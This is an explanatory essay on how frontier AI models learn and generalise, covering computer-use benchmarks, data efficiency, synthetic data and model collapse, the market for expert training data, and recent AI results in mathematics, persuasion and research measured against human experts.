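A model that could learn any new task while working on it would not need separate training for each one. According to Dwarkesh Patel's June 2026 essay *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* (Dwarkesh Podcast), AI companies are betting on roughly this. They hope that practice on millions of checkable tasks will produce a general ability to plan, recover from mistakes and learn from new information within a single session.

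Games that a model has never seen are a natural test of skill transfer. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* reports a paper by the computer scientist Julian Togelius and his colleagues, who write that a language model facing an unseen game will almost certainly fail. That claim quickly became outdated, because the best models have since improved sharply on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3. Togelius and his colleagues also point out that small changes to a game can defeat a program that plays the original at a superhuman level. This is little evidence about language models, because it concerns networks trained on one game, which have no way of reading the new rules.

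Failure at a new game is hard to interpret. A model that learns quickly may still fail because it misread the screen or ran out of room for its record of earlier moves. Testing it on a text version of the same game would help separate these causes. Success is also hard to interpret, because a "new" game may share most of its rules with many older ones. It would be more informative to count how many attempts models and people each need, and to see how the count changes as the rules become less like those of familiar games.

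Patel thinks that transfer from trained tasks to new ones may be limited. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, told him that a model trained on short stretches of text may perform worse on long ones. Patel asks how models will get from office work to building a company if they can't generalise from short tasks to long ones. He admits that he may be reading too much into the remark, and he probably is, because Amodei was talking about how much text a model handles at once.

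### The case of computer use

Office workers spend much of the day clicking, typing and moving between programs. This work is often easy to check automatically, because a program can verify that an order went through or a form reached the tax office. Patel therefore finds it strange that models have improved much more slowly at this work than at programming and mathematics.

He mentions two ordinary reasons: models see less good visual material than text in their early training, and video quickly uses up the space they have for keeping track of a task. His main explanation is that a domain must also be what he calls *grindable*, meaning that developers can run many attempts in parallel, each from an identical starting point, in a simulation they can reset. For a programming task, they can give each of a thousand copies of the model its own copy of the same software. This wouldn't work for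 Amazon's checkout, because Amazon would detect the bots and block them.

The identical starting point matters because algorithms such as GRPO score each attempt against the average of its group. Suppose eight copies of a model try to buy a concert ticket on a real website and only one ticket is left. The first copy to arrive succeeds and the other seven fail, however well they navigate the site. Training would then reward whatever the first copy did. If each model had its own copy of the site with one ticket left, a difference in reward would reflect a difference in skill.

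Developers can build imitation websites for models to practise on. This now takes a lot of human labour, but Patel expects progress to speed up once models can build good imitations themselves. He is more worried about skills such as winning court cases or getting a candidate elected, because nobody can simulate a trial or an election well, or replay it thousands of times like a game of Go.

METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) helps assess whether computer use is really improving more slowly. It compares progress on nine benchmarks and on Tesla's self-driving software. METR, which evaluates AI systems, defines a model's 50% *time horizon* as the length of task that the model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The estimate assumes that the odds of failure grow by a constant factor each time a task's length doubles. With a typical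 slope of 0.6, that factor is e^0.6, or about 1.8, so a model with a horizon of one hour would complete about 35% of two-hour tasks.

In software, mathematics and science questions, the best models of early 2025 had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, doubling every two to six months. In visual computer use, horizons were 40 to 100 times shorter but were growing at a similar rate. A 50-fold gap is between five and six doublings, so at four months per doubling, computer use was about two years behind. On this evidence, computer use started from a lower level but improved about as fast, which is a different problem from the one Patel sets out to explain.

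The evidence on this point is weak. For OSWorld, the main test of visual computer use in the comparison, METR had only overall scores and had to assume the slope. The OSWorld paper traced 75% of the failures it examined to inaccurate mouse clicks, so the short horizon may reflect poor aim more than poor understanding of the task. As METR notes, nearly all benchmarks are cheap to run and score, which makes them easy to improve on through reinforcement learning. A comparison of benchmarks therefore leaves out most of the domains in which Patel expects progress to stall. Tesla's self-driving software, the one system tested outside benchmarks, improved far more slowly, with a doubling time of about 20 months. It is a separate system, so it could not have benefited from what language models learned elsewhere.

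Tests of computer use have since become much longer. The tasks in the original OSWorld took people a median of about 112 seconds. People completed about 73% of them, while the best systems at the time completed a little over 40%, according to Epoch AI. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reports that OSWorld's successor has 108 tasks that take people a median of about 1.6 hours, roughly 50 times as long. The paper introducing the new test, *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), gives an average of more than 250 steps per task, up from fewer than 30. It also describes 31 self-hosted websites, the kind of resettable copy that Patel says developers need.

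Scores on OSWorld 2.0 come in two forms, and they can look very different. If task i earns a score sᵢ between 0 and 1, and there are N tasks, then, in the notation of *RSIAgent* (2026),

Partial = 100 × Σ sᵢ / N

Binary = 100 × (number of tasks with sᵢ = 1) / N

If an agent earns 0.8 on nine tasks and finishes a tenth, its partial score is 82 and its binary score is 10. The partial score is better for noticing early progress, but the binary score is closer to what an employer would care about, since someone still has to finish a tax return that is 80% complete. *RSIAgent* also used only the 82 tasks that run offline, so its results are not directly comparable with scores on all 108.

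Agents also fail in different ways on the new test. They lose track of constraints, forget information they found earlier or fail to check their work. Programmers have to avoid the same mistakes, so the new test is better than the old one for detecting transfer from programming. If training on long programming tasks made a model more careful at booking travel, without any practice on travel websites, that would be good evidence of the kind of transfer AI companies hope to produce.

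### Are recent models specialising?

Adam Hunt, a researcher at Cambridge, argues that the latest language models are becoming more specialised instead of more versatile. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher bets $100 billion will flow into training data* summarises his case. He says models keep improving at programming and advanced mathematics, while their language quality and simple logic stagnate or decline. In his view, reinforcement learning works well in areas such as programming, which have clear rewards and complete training data, but other areas lack both. He thinks earlier models seemed general as a side effect of learning from text on every subject. Hunt is only about 40% confident in his argument, and he allows that developers might combine specialised models into something more general.

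In the weak form of Patel's claim, a model's abilities become more uneven even though they all improve, as when its score rises from 50 to 90 in mathematics but only from 60 to 65 in writing. His account of which domains are easy to train on gives a good reason to expect this. In the strong form, the writing score would have to fall.

Andrew Ho, who left OpenAI after eight months, supports the weak form. He thinks language models generalise poorly and perform inconsistently even in programming, and he reports that models such as GPT-5.6 Sol succeed at only about 30% of complex analyses in bioinformatics. Ho now sells training data for such tasks, so he has a commercial interest in the view that models need more of it. We also can't tell from a low score in one field whether that field is falling behind, because that would require scores from several generations of models.

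The common factor in benchmark scores is limited evidence against the strong form. SimpleBench, a set of everyday reasoning puzzles, had almost as much weight in that factor as the science and programming tests, so models that were better at those subjects also tended to be better at simple logic. But the analysis predates the latest models. Most of the heavily weighted benchmarks also test mathematics, programming or science, so models could get worse at writing prose without lowering their scores on these benchmarks. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may score low on its index despite being very capable in its own field.

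When Qwen3-14B was trained on mathematics, imitation made it worse at ordinary tasks, while reinforcement learning made it slightly better at them. Hunt blames reinforcement learning for the specialisation. On this evidence it is the less likely cause, although commercial developers train for much longer and on far more problems.

Some researchers would welcome specialisation. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) argues that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way and that a system can be extremely useful without being general. This is advice about what to build, so it has no bearing on whether Hunt is right about the models companies are building now.

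To test Hunt's strong claim, someone could give several generations of models from one developer the same writing tasks and simple puzzles, with fresh questions each time so that the answers could not have leaked into the training data. Readers would judge the prose without knowing which model wrote it. If the claim is right, the newer models would do worse than the older ones.

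## How much data people and models need

If skills transfer poorly between domains, a model has to learn most of them separately, and the amount of data it needs for general ability depends on how much each skill takes. People appear to need far less data than models. In a June 2026 essay for Dwarkesh Podcast, Dwarkesh Patel estimates that a person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour. At 16 waking hours a day, this comes to 32,000 words a day and about 210 million by the age of 18, which he rounds to 200 million. He puts the training text of the most capable models at tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion is 50,000 times as much as a person gets, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times as much. Patel describes the gap as "close to a million fold", which would require about 200 trillion tokens.

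Some of the assumptions behind this ratio hardly matter. English text has roughly four tokens for every three words, so counting both sides in tokens would lower the ratio by a quarter. If people took in only 1,000 words an hour, it would double. The breadth of what a model learns matters more. A model trained on 100 trillion tokens has been trained on text about law, medicine and programming in dozens of languages, and nobody learns all that from 200 million words. If we counted the model's knowledge as that of a thousand specialists, the ratio per specialist would fall from 500,000 to 500, although there is no good way to decide how many specialists to count.

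Driving is a fairer comparison, because a self-driving system learns only one skill. A teenager learns to drive with about 20 hours of practice. Patel estimates that Waymo and Tesla have needed at least 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as a teenager, even if all 16 years of the teenager's earlier life count as training. But new drivers crash more often than people would accept from a robot taxi, so part of the extra data is needed to meet a higher standard.

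### Senses, evolution and size

People also learn from what they see, hear and touch, which Patel puts at tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood. At 100 billion, the gap between people and models shrinks to between 100 and 1,000 times. He replies that blind and deaf people are as intelligent as everyone else, and that a deaf person who relies on reading and signing takes in far fewer than 200 million words. This is good evidence that no single sense is essential, but it doesn't show that people could do without sensory experience altogether. A blind person still hears, touches things and moves around, and nearly every child can act on the world and find out what happens.

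Evolution may have already given people much of what a model has to learn. Patel objects that the human genome holds about 3 gigabytes, while a frontier model takes up terabytes, so the genome is too small to store the connections of a trained brain. But a little inherited guidance can greatly reduce the data a learner needs. Someone who knows that a taxi fare is a fixed charge plus a price per kilometre can work out every fare from two receipts. Without that knowledge, they would need a receipt for each distance. A small genome could therefore explain much of the gap between how much data people and models need. Patel thinks that evolution found a good way to learn. If he is right, better algorithms could narrow the gap, whether people or automated researchers find them.

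His better reply is that educated adults still learn faster than trained models. A programmer can learn another programming language without a hundred professors, while a model already trained on trillions of words still needs large numbers of expert examples for each new skill. Catching up with evolution and childhood therefore cannot be the whole explanation for why models need more data than people.

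Size might also help, since larger models need less data to reach the same level. A human brain has about 100 trillion synapses, compared with perhaps 5 trillion parameters in a frontier model. Patel uses the scaling law from DeepMind's 2022 Chinchilla study to argue that size cannot close the gap. The law predicts a model's average training penalty, L, from its number of parameters, N, and its number of training tokens, D:

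L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

E is the part of the penalty that no model can remove, and the other letters are constants that DeepMind fitted to its experiments. When a developer divides a fixed amount of computation optimally between model size and data, the second term is β/α times as large as the third. An infinitely large model would have no second term, so it could reach the same penalty with (1 + β/α)^(1/β) times less data. With α = 0.34 and β = 0.28, this factor is about 8.5. Patel rounds it to 10, which is far smaller than a ratio of 50,000.

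The calculation covers only larger versions of current models, not learners that work differently. It may also slightly underestimate how much data larger models could save. Companies often train models that are too small to make the best use of their training compute, because smaller models are cheaper to run, and enlarging these models could save more data.

### Models trained on a child's share of text

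Since 2023, researchers have tested the comparison more directly in a contest called BabyLM, which limits models to roughly the amount of language a child encounters. *BabyLM Turns 4 and Goes Multilingual* (Choshen, Cotterell and colleagues, 2026) sets out the 2026 rules, which allow 100 million words in one English track and 10 million in another. A new track covers a mixture of English, Dutch and Chinese. Models may go through their text about ten times. *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026), a report on one entry, explains that the English limits are in words rather than tokens because one word can produce several tokens.

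BLiMP, a common test of grammar, consists of 67,000 pairs of sentences such as "The cats sleep" and "The cats sleeps". A model gets a pair right if it gives the correct sentence a higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *A retrospective analysis on the use of LLMs to study infant syntax* (Bazin, Barberousse and Yvon, 2026), a review of such work, reports best model scores of 81% after training on 10 million words and 86% after 100 million. Individual people score about 90%, and the combined judgement of a group scores 96%.

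Children do better than language models on harder grammar. By the age of five, when they have heard about 50 million words, they handle sentences much as adults do. A GPT-2 model trained on 10 million words scored only 65% on constructions that linguists cite when debating whether children could learn grammar from examples alone. Models trained on either 10 million or 50 million words barely beat chance at forming questions.

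A model can learn most of ordinary grammar from a child-sized amount of text, so a ratio of 500,000 greatly overstates the gap between the data children and models need. For question formation, five times as much text made no difference, which suggests that the models learn differently from children, not just more slowly. Bazin and colleagues draw a similar conclusion from the finding that replacing speech to children with Wikipedia made no consistent difference to the models' scores.

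Recent progress has been slow. Charpentier, Choshen and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the Third BabyLM Challenge*, report that the best entry trained on 10 million words scored 58.3 on the language tasks, against 57.3 for the previous year's winning design. With 100 million words, the best entry scored 58.4, below that design's 63.0. Models also still scored lower than people on GLUE, a set of tests of language understanding.

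The only entry trained on pictures as well as text did worse than the organisers' own models. This is weak evidence against the importance of the senses, because captioned photographs are a poor substitute for a child's experience, and the organisers accept that the format of the images they supplied may have held entrants back.

### Learning once and learning in every session

A lawyer who wants a contract in her firm's style may need to give a model only two old contracts. Those are the data the model needs within the session, but it first had to train on trillions of tokens to be able to use them.

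Defenders of current methods argue for counting only the session's data because the lawyer never has to supply the training text and the developer pays for training only once. If a developer spends $1 billion on training and the model runs for 10 billion sessions, training adds 10 cents to the cost of each session. Patel accepts this argument for common office tasks.

However, a model's ability to learn within a session comes from training. BabyLM's organisers considered testing models with a few worked examples in the prompt, but found that models trained on so little text could not reliably learn from them. Charpentier and colleagues cite research in which the internal mechanism for such learning developed only after training on 2.5 to 5 billion tokens.

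Learning within a session also works best when the task resembles something in the training data. Patel thinks even software engineers face unfamiliar problems every day. When a few examples in the prompt are not enough, the developer has to collect more training data. Counting only the session's data is therefore reasonable for common tasks but misleading for rare ones, which include most work at the edge of human knowledge.

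### Better algorithms or better data

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to train a language model to a given level had halved about every 8 months since 2012, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 14 months. Over four years, halving every 8 months means a 64-fold reduction, but the interval includes reductions from about 11-fold to almost 800-fold. The estimate doesn't measure savings in data, because a method that uses less computation per word can still need as many words. Patel doubts that sample efficiency in training has improved much in the last few years, and thinks that developers have mainly broadened and improved their data.

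BabyLM offers some evidence that algorithms affect how much data a model needs. ELC-BERT, the 2023 winner, scored 80% on BLiMP with 10 million words, while the older GPT-2 design scored 75% with 100 million. ELC-BERT appears to need less than a tenth as much data to match GPT-2's score, but part of its lead may come from extra computation, because the 2023 rules did not limit how many times a model could train on the same text.

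Better data can look like a better algorithm because both raise a model's score without increasing the number of training words. In *Qwenfant*, Edman and Fraser (2026) describe a model that they improved in steps and that led the 2026 multilingual track when they submitted it.

| Change | Average score |
|---|---|
| Organisers' starting model | 38.9 |
| Edman and Fraser's own starting model | 39.5 |
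| Joining short examples into longer passages | 45.8 |
| Having a language model shorten and translate the text | 48.5 |
| Enlarging the model | 49.3 |
| Reading character by character | 50.2 |

About 9 of the 11 points came from preparing the data differently rather than from a better learner. Nearly 3 of those points came from using a language model to shorten and translate the text, and that model had learned from far more text than the contest allows. BabyLM's rules count the words such a model generates but not the words it was trained on, so the count understates the data behind the result.

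A developer could separate the effects of data and algorithms by training an old algorithm on new data and a new algorithm on old data. Outsiders can't do this for commercial models because companies rarely release the data. Patel offers indirect evidence that data drive progress. Open models trail the best closed ones by only about four months. He reasons that rivals can collect data by querying a public model but can't copy its training methods that way. This inference is weak because methods also spread when researchers publish them or change employers.

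### The market for expert examples

Developers buy many of their examples from specialists. Patel mentions job advertisements for people who turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers who write realistic securities filings. According to the Swedish news report *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* (Dagens PS), specialists also write medical cases, legal questions and mathematical problems hard enough to make a model fail, and then correct its answers.

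Most of the available figures come from Mercor, a company that recruits such specialists for AI developers. In November 2026 it raised $750 million at a valuation of $20 billion. NDTV's *At 23, Two Indian-Origin Billionaires Double Wealth, Now Worth $4.2 Billion Each* includes a post by Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, who wrote that the company's annualized sales had grown from $1 million to $3 billion in 27 months. The $3 billion is the latest month's sales of $250 million multiplied by twelve.

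Mercor's revenue over a longer period was lower. It was $614 million for the first half of 2026, according to a report by the news site The Information on a Mercor financial document, as described in *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026). About 91% came from companies that build foundation models, the large general models behind products like ChatGPT. Mercor pays roughly two-thirds of its revenue to contractors.

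Mercor also says it pays out more than $4 million a day, at an average of $111 an hour. That would buy about 36,000 hours of work a day, or 4,500 people working eight-hour days. Foody told Fast Company that AI companies want three to four times as much as Mercor can supply, and he argues in *Organizing human intelligence for the entire economy* (Foody, 2026) that demand for specialised knowledge grows as models become more capable. He has an obvious interest in that view. Mercor's specialists also test models as well as teach them, so its sales are higher than the need for training data alone would explain. Still, its customers would presumably spend less if they had a cheaper way to teach models the same skills.

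Writing useful tasks may be getting harder. Dagens PS describes a mathematician, Bogdan Grechuk, who writes problems he is convinced no model will solve within two years, then gives them to the latest version of ChatGPT and sees the answer half an hour later.

Andrew Ho, a former OpenAI researcher who now sells training data, argues that existing data barely cover most economically important skills. In remarks quoted by The Decoder, he says a record of good work contains only the path someone took, which makes the alternatives hard to judge. Suppose a negotiator accepts an offer of $90,000. The record doesn't show whether she could have got $100,000 or whether asking for it would have ended the talks. A model can copy her choice from the record but can't learn how good it was. Developers can try the alternatives in a simulation if a task is repeatable, but negotiations are hard to repeat.

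Ho, who has a seller's interest in the forecast, expects AI companies to spend more than $100 billion on targeted data in the coming years. That would equal over 30 years of Mercor's sales at their latest rate. His point about missing alternatives is stronger, but people learn to negotiate from experience that also lacks them, so his point is as much about how models learn as about what employers record.

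### The stock of human text

General text is limited too. Villalobos, Anson Ho and colleagues (2024) estimate in *Will we run out of data?* that the stock of public text written by people is around 300 trillion tokens, after adjusting for quality and repetition. They expected models to use all of it at some point between 2026 and 2032 if trends continued. Patel's range of tens to hundreds of trillions suggests that the largest training sets are now close to the size of that stock. But training sets can include repeated and machine-written text, so their size doesn't prove that the stock has run out.

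The remaining text may improve models less than its volume suggests. Under the Chinchilla law, going from 100 trillion to 300 trillion tokens multiplies the data term by 3^(−0.28), or about 0.74, so the last two-thirds of the stock would remove only about a quarter of that term. Villalobos and colleagues suggest three ways to keep improving models once the stock is used up: synthetic data (text written by models), transfer from fields with plenty of data, and more efficient learning. Progress on transfer and efficiency is uncertain, so further improvement depends heavily on synthetic data.

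### Training on machine-written text

Models that train repeatedly on their own output can lose what they learned from people. Shumailov and colleagues reported this effect, called *model collapse*, in 2024. *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* (2025) describes the usual set-up, in which each model trains only on text from the previous one and successive models gradually lose information about the real data.

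When each model learns from the previous model's output, rare things are the most likely to disappear. If one word in a thousand is "heron" and each new model learns word frequencies from a sample of 1,000 words, the first sample has a 37% chance (0.999¹⁰⁰⁰) of not containing "heron". A model trained on a sample without the word gives it a probability of zero, and no later model can recover it. Other words disappear in the same way until only one remains, which *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (2024) defines as total collapse.

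Real training sets are much larger, so chance alone works slowly, but a low temperature speeds up the process. With the capital of Switzerland, for example, a temperature of 0.5 raised the probability of Bern from 0.6 to about 0.78. If a second model learned from those answers and used the same temperature, Bern would reach about 0.94, and Zurich would fall from its original 0.3 to 0.06. This helps when a question has one right answer, but it would soon make ordinary prose monotonous.

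When models train on the output of earlier models, keeping the original data prevents errors from growing without limit. *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* (2024) compares replacing the old data in each generation with adding new data to it. In a simple linear model, replacing the data makes the error grow in proportion to the number of generations, so it is 100 times as large after 100 generations as after one. If the data accumulate, the error added by generation i is about 1/i² of the first generation's, and the total never exceeds π²/6 (about 1.64) times the first generation's error.

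However, *Recursive Learning Without Collapse* cites work in which a model trained on accumulated data did worse than one trained on real data alone. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a theoretical result in which collapse persists even when developers mix real and synthetic data. Researchers disagree partly because they use "collapse" both for errors that grow without limit and for milder problems such as a loss of variety.

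A checker adds information that the old data lacks by marking which outputs are right, so the next model can learn from those alone. Similarly, AlphaGo Zero could learn entirely from its own games because the rules determined who had won.

Checking solutions for correctness doesn't keep them varied. When Chen and colleagues trained a model for many passes on the same checked problems, it lost some of the rarer solutions that other problems required. Where no checker exists, as in Ho's case of work with unknown alternatives, more machine-written examples can't show which choices were good, so developers still need human judgement or real-world results.

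## What frontier systems have done relative to human experts

AI models have made their clearest advances relative to human experts in mathematics, where they have a large body of human writing to learn from and, increasingly, software that can check proofs. In mid-2024, high-school problems were still difficult for them, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath*. By late 2026, they had solved problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

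Cunningham's grades of superhuman performance compare errors, and in mathematics an error usually means failing to solve a problem. The grade a model earns depends heavily on which problems are in the test. Suppose a field has 1,000 problems that somebody has solved and 100 that nobody has. The best mathematician can solve 200 of them, and a model solves 900 of the solved problems and 10 of the open ones. With 910 solutions, the model beats the best mathematician and earns the strong grade. It fails the super-strong grade, which compares it with the best person for each problem, because those people together solve 1,000. On a test of only the open problems, they would solve none, so the model would pass the super-strong grade with a single solution.

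### Hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath Tier 4 is Epoch AI's hardest set of problems whose authors know the answers. Scores on it rose from near zero to near 100% in 14 months.

| Model | Version of the test | Problems solved |
|---|---|---|
| Best model at the launch in July 2025 | 50 original problems | about 5% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 48 problems | 13% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 48 problems | 38% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 43 corrected problems | about 88% |
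| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | 43 corrected problems | 97.6% |

The first and last figures come from QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The others come from Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* and *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, and from a software company's blog, Digital Applied (2026).

Part of the rise in FrontierMath scores is due to corrections to the benchmark. In June 2026 Epoch AI reported errors in 42% of the problems, corrected 135 of them and removed 12. Every model's score went up while the rankings stayed much the same, so the old version probably marked some correct answers wrong. GPT-5.4 Pro's 38% on the old version is therefore too low to compare directly with the later scores.

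OpenAI paid for the benchmark and has 28 of the 48 problems in the earlier version, along with their solutions. If its models had learned those solutions, they should do better on those 28 problems than on the 20 that Epoch AI has not shared with OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that GPT-5.4 Pro did worse, solving 25% of the 28 and 55% of the 20. The difference means little with so few problems, but there is no sign that this model had learned the solutions.

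Astra scored 97.6%, which leaves about one of the 43 problems unsolved, and it later solved the last problem that no AI had solved. It fell just short of the super-strong grade, because every problem has an author who knows the answer, so the best person for each one scores 100%. It very probably passed the strong grade, since a single mathematician would struggle with problems from so many specialities. The comparison with authors is a little unfair to Astra, because an author can build a problem around an answer and take as long as necessary.

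Prior knowledge matters more on some tests. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of attacking software, but only 39% on a version rebuilt without historical vulnerabilities, according to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*.

### Problems that nobody had solved

The clearest case of a model doing what experts could not came in May 2026, when an OpenAI model disproved a conjecture that Paul Erdős had made in 1946 about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Good mathematicians had looked for the answer, and one of them, Jacob Tsimerman, had tried to disprove the conjecture and failed, as eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. Mediafax's *OpenAI susține că a rezolvat o problemă matematică* reports that independent mathematicians confirmed the proof and that another model, GPT-5.5 Pro, later reproduced the result in eight attempts.

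One success doesn't show how often a model fails. When OpenAI announced ten more results in August, Willison (2026) pointed out that it had not disclosed how many other problems it had tried. *FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) fixed its list of problems in advance. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, picked the 68 he thought most interesting and difficult from the 652 still open in August 2026. A human solution to any of them would have merited a paper in a high-level journal. Each model had one attempt per problem, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours, and had to write its proof in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step.

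GPT-6 Astra solved 2 of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. With larger budgets and repeated attempts, Astra's total rose to 5, at a total cost of over $220,000, according to Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Astra solved the first two problems in every one of its ten attempts at them, and the other three in 4 attempts out of 10. It made 172 attempts at the remaining problems, trying most of them between two and five times, and solved none. So a few of the problems were comfortably within its ability, most seemed well outside it, and spending more helped only a little.

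The Lean requirement makes the test harder than finding a proof alone. The proof about unit distances took 18 pages in ordinary language, but the Lean version ran to 1.2 million lines because it had to prove from scratch a deep result that the paper could cite. A model could find a proof and then run out of money while formalising it.

Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that people and AI systems had between them solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, and credits many of the solutions to a single OpenAI release that month. All 17 count as super-strong in the narrow sense that no person had solved them before August. A fairer comparison would be with the rate at which mathematicians solve such problems without AI, but that rate will be hard to measure now that so many of them use it.

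### Hundreds of proofs at once

On 6 October OpenAI published 722 math manuscripts by an unreleased model, in 372 groups of results. According to The Indian Express's *OpenAI releases 372 groups of math results from unreleased frontier AI model*, OpenAI had given the model about 4,000 problems, and the average result took about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. If each group answers one problem, the model succeeded on about 9% of the problems.

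OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts within a day because a sign error invalidated an argument in one and a construction used in the other two (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). It revised 14 others to fix problems with proofs, statements, hypotheses and citations (Mint, *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems that stumped researchers*). By late November, about 42% of the main results had a Lean proof. Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the manuscripts to be correct or repairable, but he also expects some errors, possibly serious ones, among those without a Lean proof (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026).

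Three withdrawals out of 722 is a low rate, but it reflects only the errors that someone had found. Experts take much longer to check the papers than the model took to write them, and some of the papers are hard to read. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop.

The human comparison is also weaker here than for unit distances. Several mathematicians doubt that anyone at OpenAI would have thought of some of the questions, and suspect that the model generated them. A question can stay open for fifty years because it is hard or because nobody was interested in it, and only solving a hard one is evidence of superhuman ability. It would help if OpenAI listed the problems its model failed on, as Sutherland has asked.

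The same model had already produced a solution to the much more famous Navier–Stokes problem, which is whether the equations for fluid flow can break down, so that speeds grow without limit. In September OpenAI put about 10,000 AI agents to work on it, and after 88 hours they had a proof that this can happen. Another model spent 17 hours formalising the proof in Lean (International Business Times' *OpenAI Says AI Agents Solved $1M Navier-Stokes Math Problem In 88 Hours*).

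Mathematicians who spoke to NPR for *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* (2026) believe that OpenAI's 166-page proof is correct, but have learned very little from it. They also thought that people were close to solving the problem themselves. OpenAI began its effort after hearing rumours that Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge had solved a related problem, and it denies their allegation that it used their data and ideas. Nobody had the answer beforehand, but people knew a good deal about where to look for it. The model found a proof first, using a very large amount of computing, but it is harder to say that it did something human mathematicians could not.

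### What a computer check leaves open

Lean can confirm that a formal proof establishes a formal statement. Someone still has to check that the formal statement means what the mathematicians intended, and that the paper explains the proof that Lean verified.

For Navier–Stokes, the second of these checks failed. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) reports that a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the one in the paper. Hansen thinks the Lean version does solve the problem, and OpenAI says that its models may have found two different proofs. The result probably stands, but the paper's argument may not have been checked by a computer.

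In late October OpenAI claimed to have disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which sets a limit on how fast any algorithm can solve a central problem in computer science. Szeider (2026), in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, found that the formal statement correctly expresses the intended result, though with a weaker bound than the one in OpenAI's paper, but he did not judge the proof. He also calculated that the new algorithm just tries every possibility unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Anthropic has announced a similar result, and in December Eurasia Review's *Can AI Really Find The Best Answer?* (2026) still described both as claims.

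OpenAI's paper of 24 November on multiplying matrices (grids of numbers) is less settled. The textbook method takes roughly n³ steps for two n-by-n grids, and no method can take fewer than about n², because the result has n² entries. The paper claims that the best possible exponent is exactly 9/4, but its Lean proof covers only algorithms that don't use division, as Mediafax notes. The mathematician Zhi-Wei Sun claims that the exponent is 2, so at least one of the two claims is wrong (Kasanmascheff describes both in *OpenAI Claims to Have Found the Fundamental Speed Limit of Matrix Multiplication*).

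Or Zamir and Ryan Williams, two computer scientists who read the paper, noticed that one of its intermediate steps would by itself solve a problem open since the early 1970s. OpenAI had not announced this, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*. The step has not been fully checked in Lean separately, and experts have not yet confirmed it. OpenAI also claims to have solved part of the Yang–Mills problem, another of the seven problems that carry a $1 million prize, but a committee of physicists is keeping the 1,147-page proof private until the committee is convinced it is correct.

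Physical Superintelligence, a smaller company, handled the checking better. One of its employees used Anthropic's Fable 5.2 to settle an 18-year-old conjecture about quantum computing, and the company showed the proof to specialists before publishing it. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people who made the conjecture, considers the proof correct, although he doesn't fully understand it (UA.News' *AI at PSI helped solve an 18-year quantum computing problem*). A person chose the problem and worked on it with the model, so the result is a joint achievement.

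### Persuasion and an enzyme

Fewer cases outside mathematics have a clear standard, but persuasion is one. In the preprint *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (2026), Hackenburg and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford report that AI systems were more persuasive than debate champions. The systems were also nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

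The human standard is unusually high, since most studies of this kind use ordinary volunteers. Persuasion has no answer that someone could have known in advance, and the donations measure it without relying on anyone's opinion of the arguments. A system that beats the average champion earns the weak grade, though against a very strong group. To earn the strong grade, it would also have to beat the best of them. An advantage in written conversation might not carry over to a doorstep, where a canvasser can smile and is harder to ignore.

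In September Anthropic said that Claude had helped to discover a new enzyme system. It is unclear how much of the discovery was new. A research group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and shared its findings with Claude, according to the New York Times' *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026). If the group's account is right, Claude may have contributed a step to work that people had mostly done, and the case is little evidence of how its abilities compare with theirs. Comparing what the researchers gave Claude with what it gave back could settle much of this.

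### Research that nobody can check automatically

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the questions behind two unpublished machine learning papers, so the agents could not look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the original authors rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers ended much the same way.

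Two cases are very few, and an author may be a harsh judge of a rival answer to their own question. Still, the result contrasts sharply with mathematics, where models of the same generation were helping to solve decades-old problems. An Erdős problem has an exact statement and a proof can be checked, whereas a machine learning researcher must decide which experiments would be convincing and when the evidence is good enough. The test required only the level of a competent researcher, and the authors judged that the agents fell short of it.

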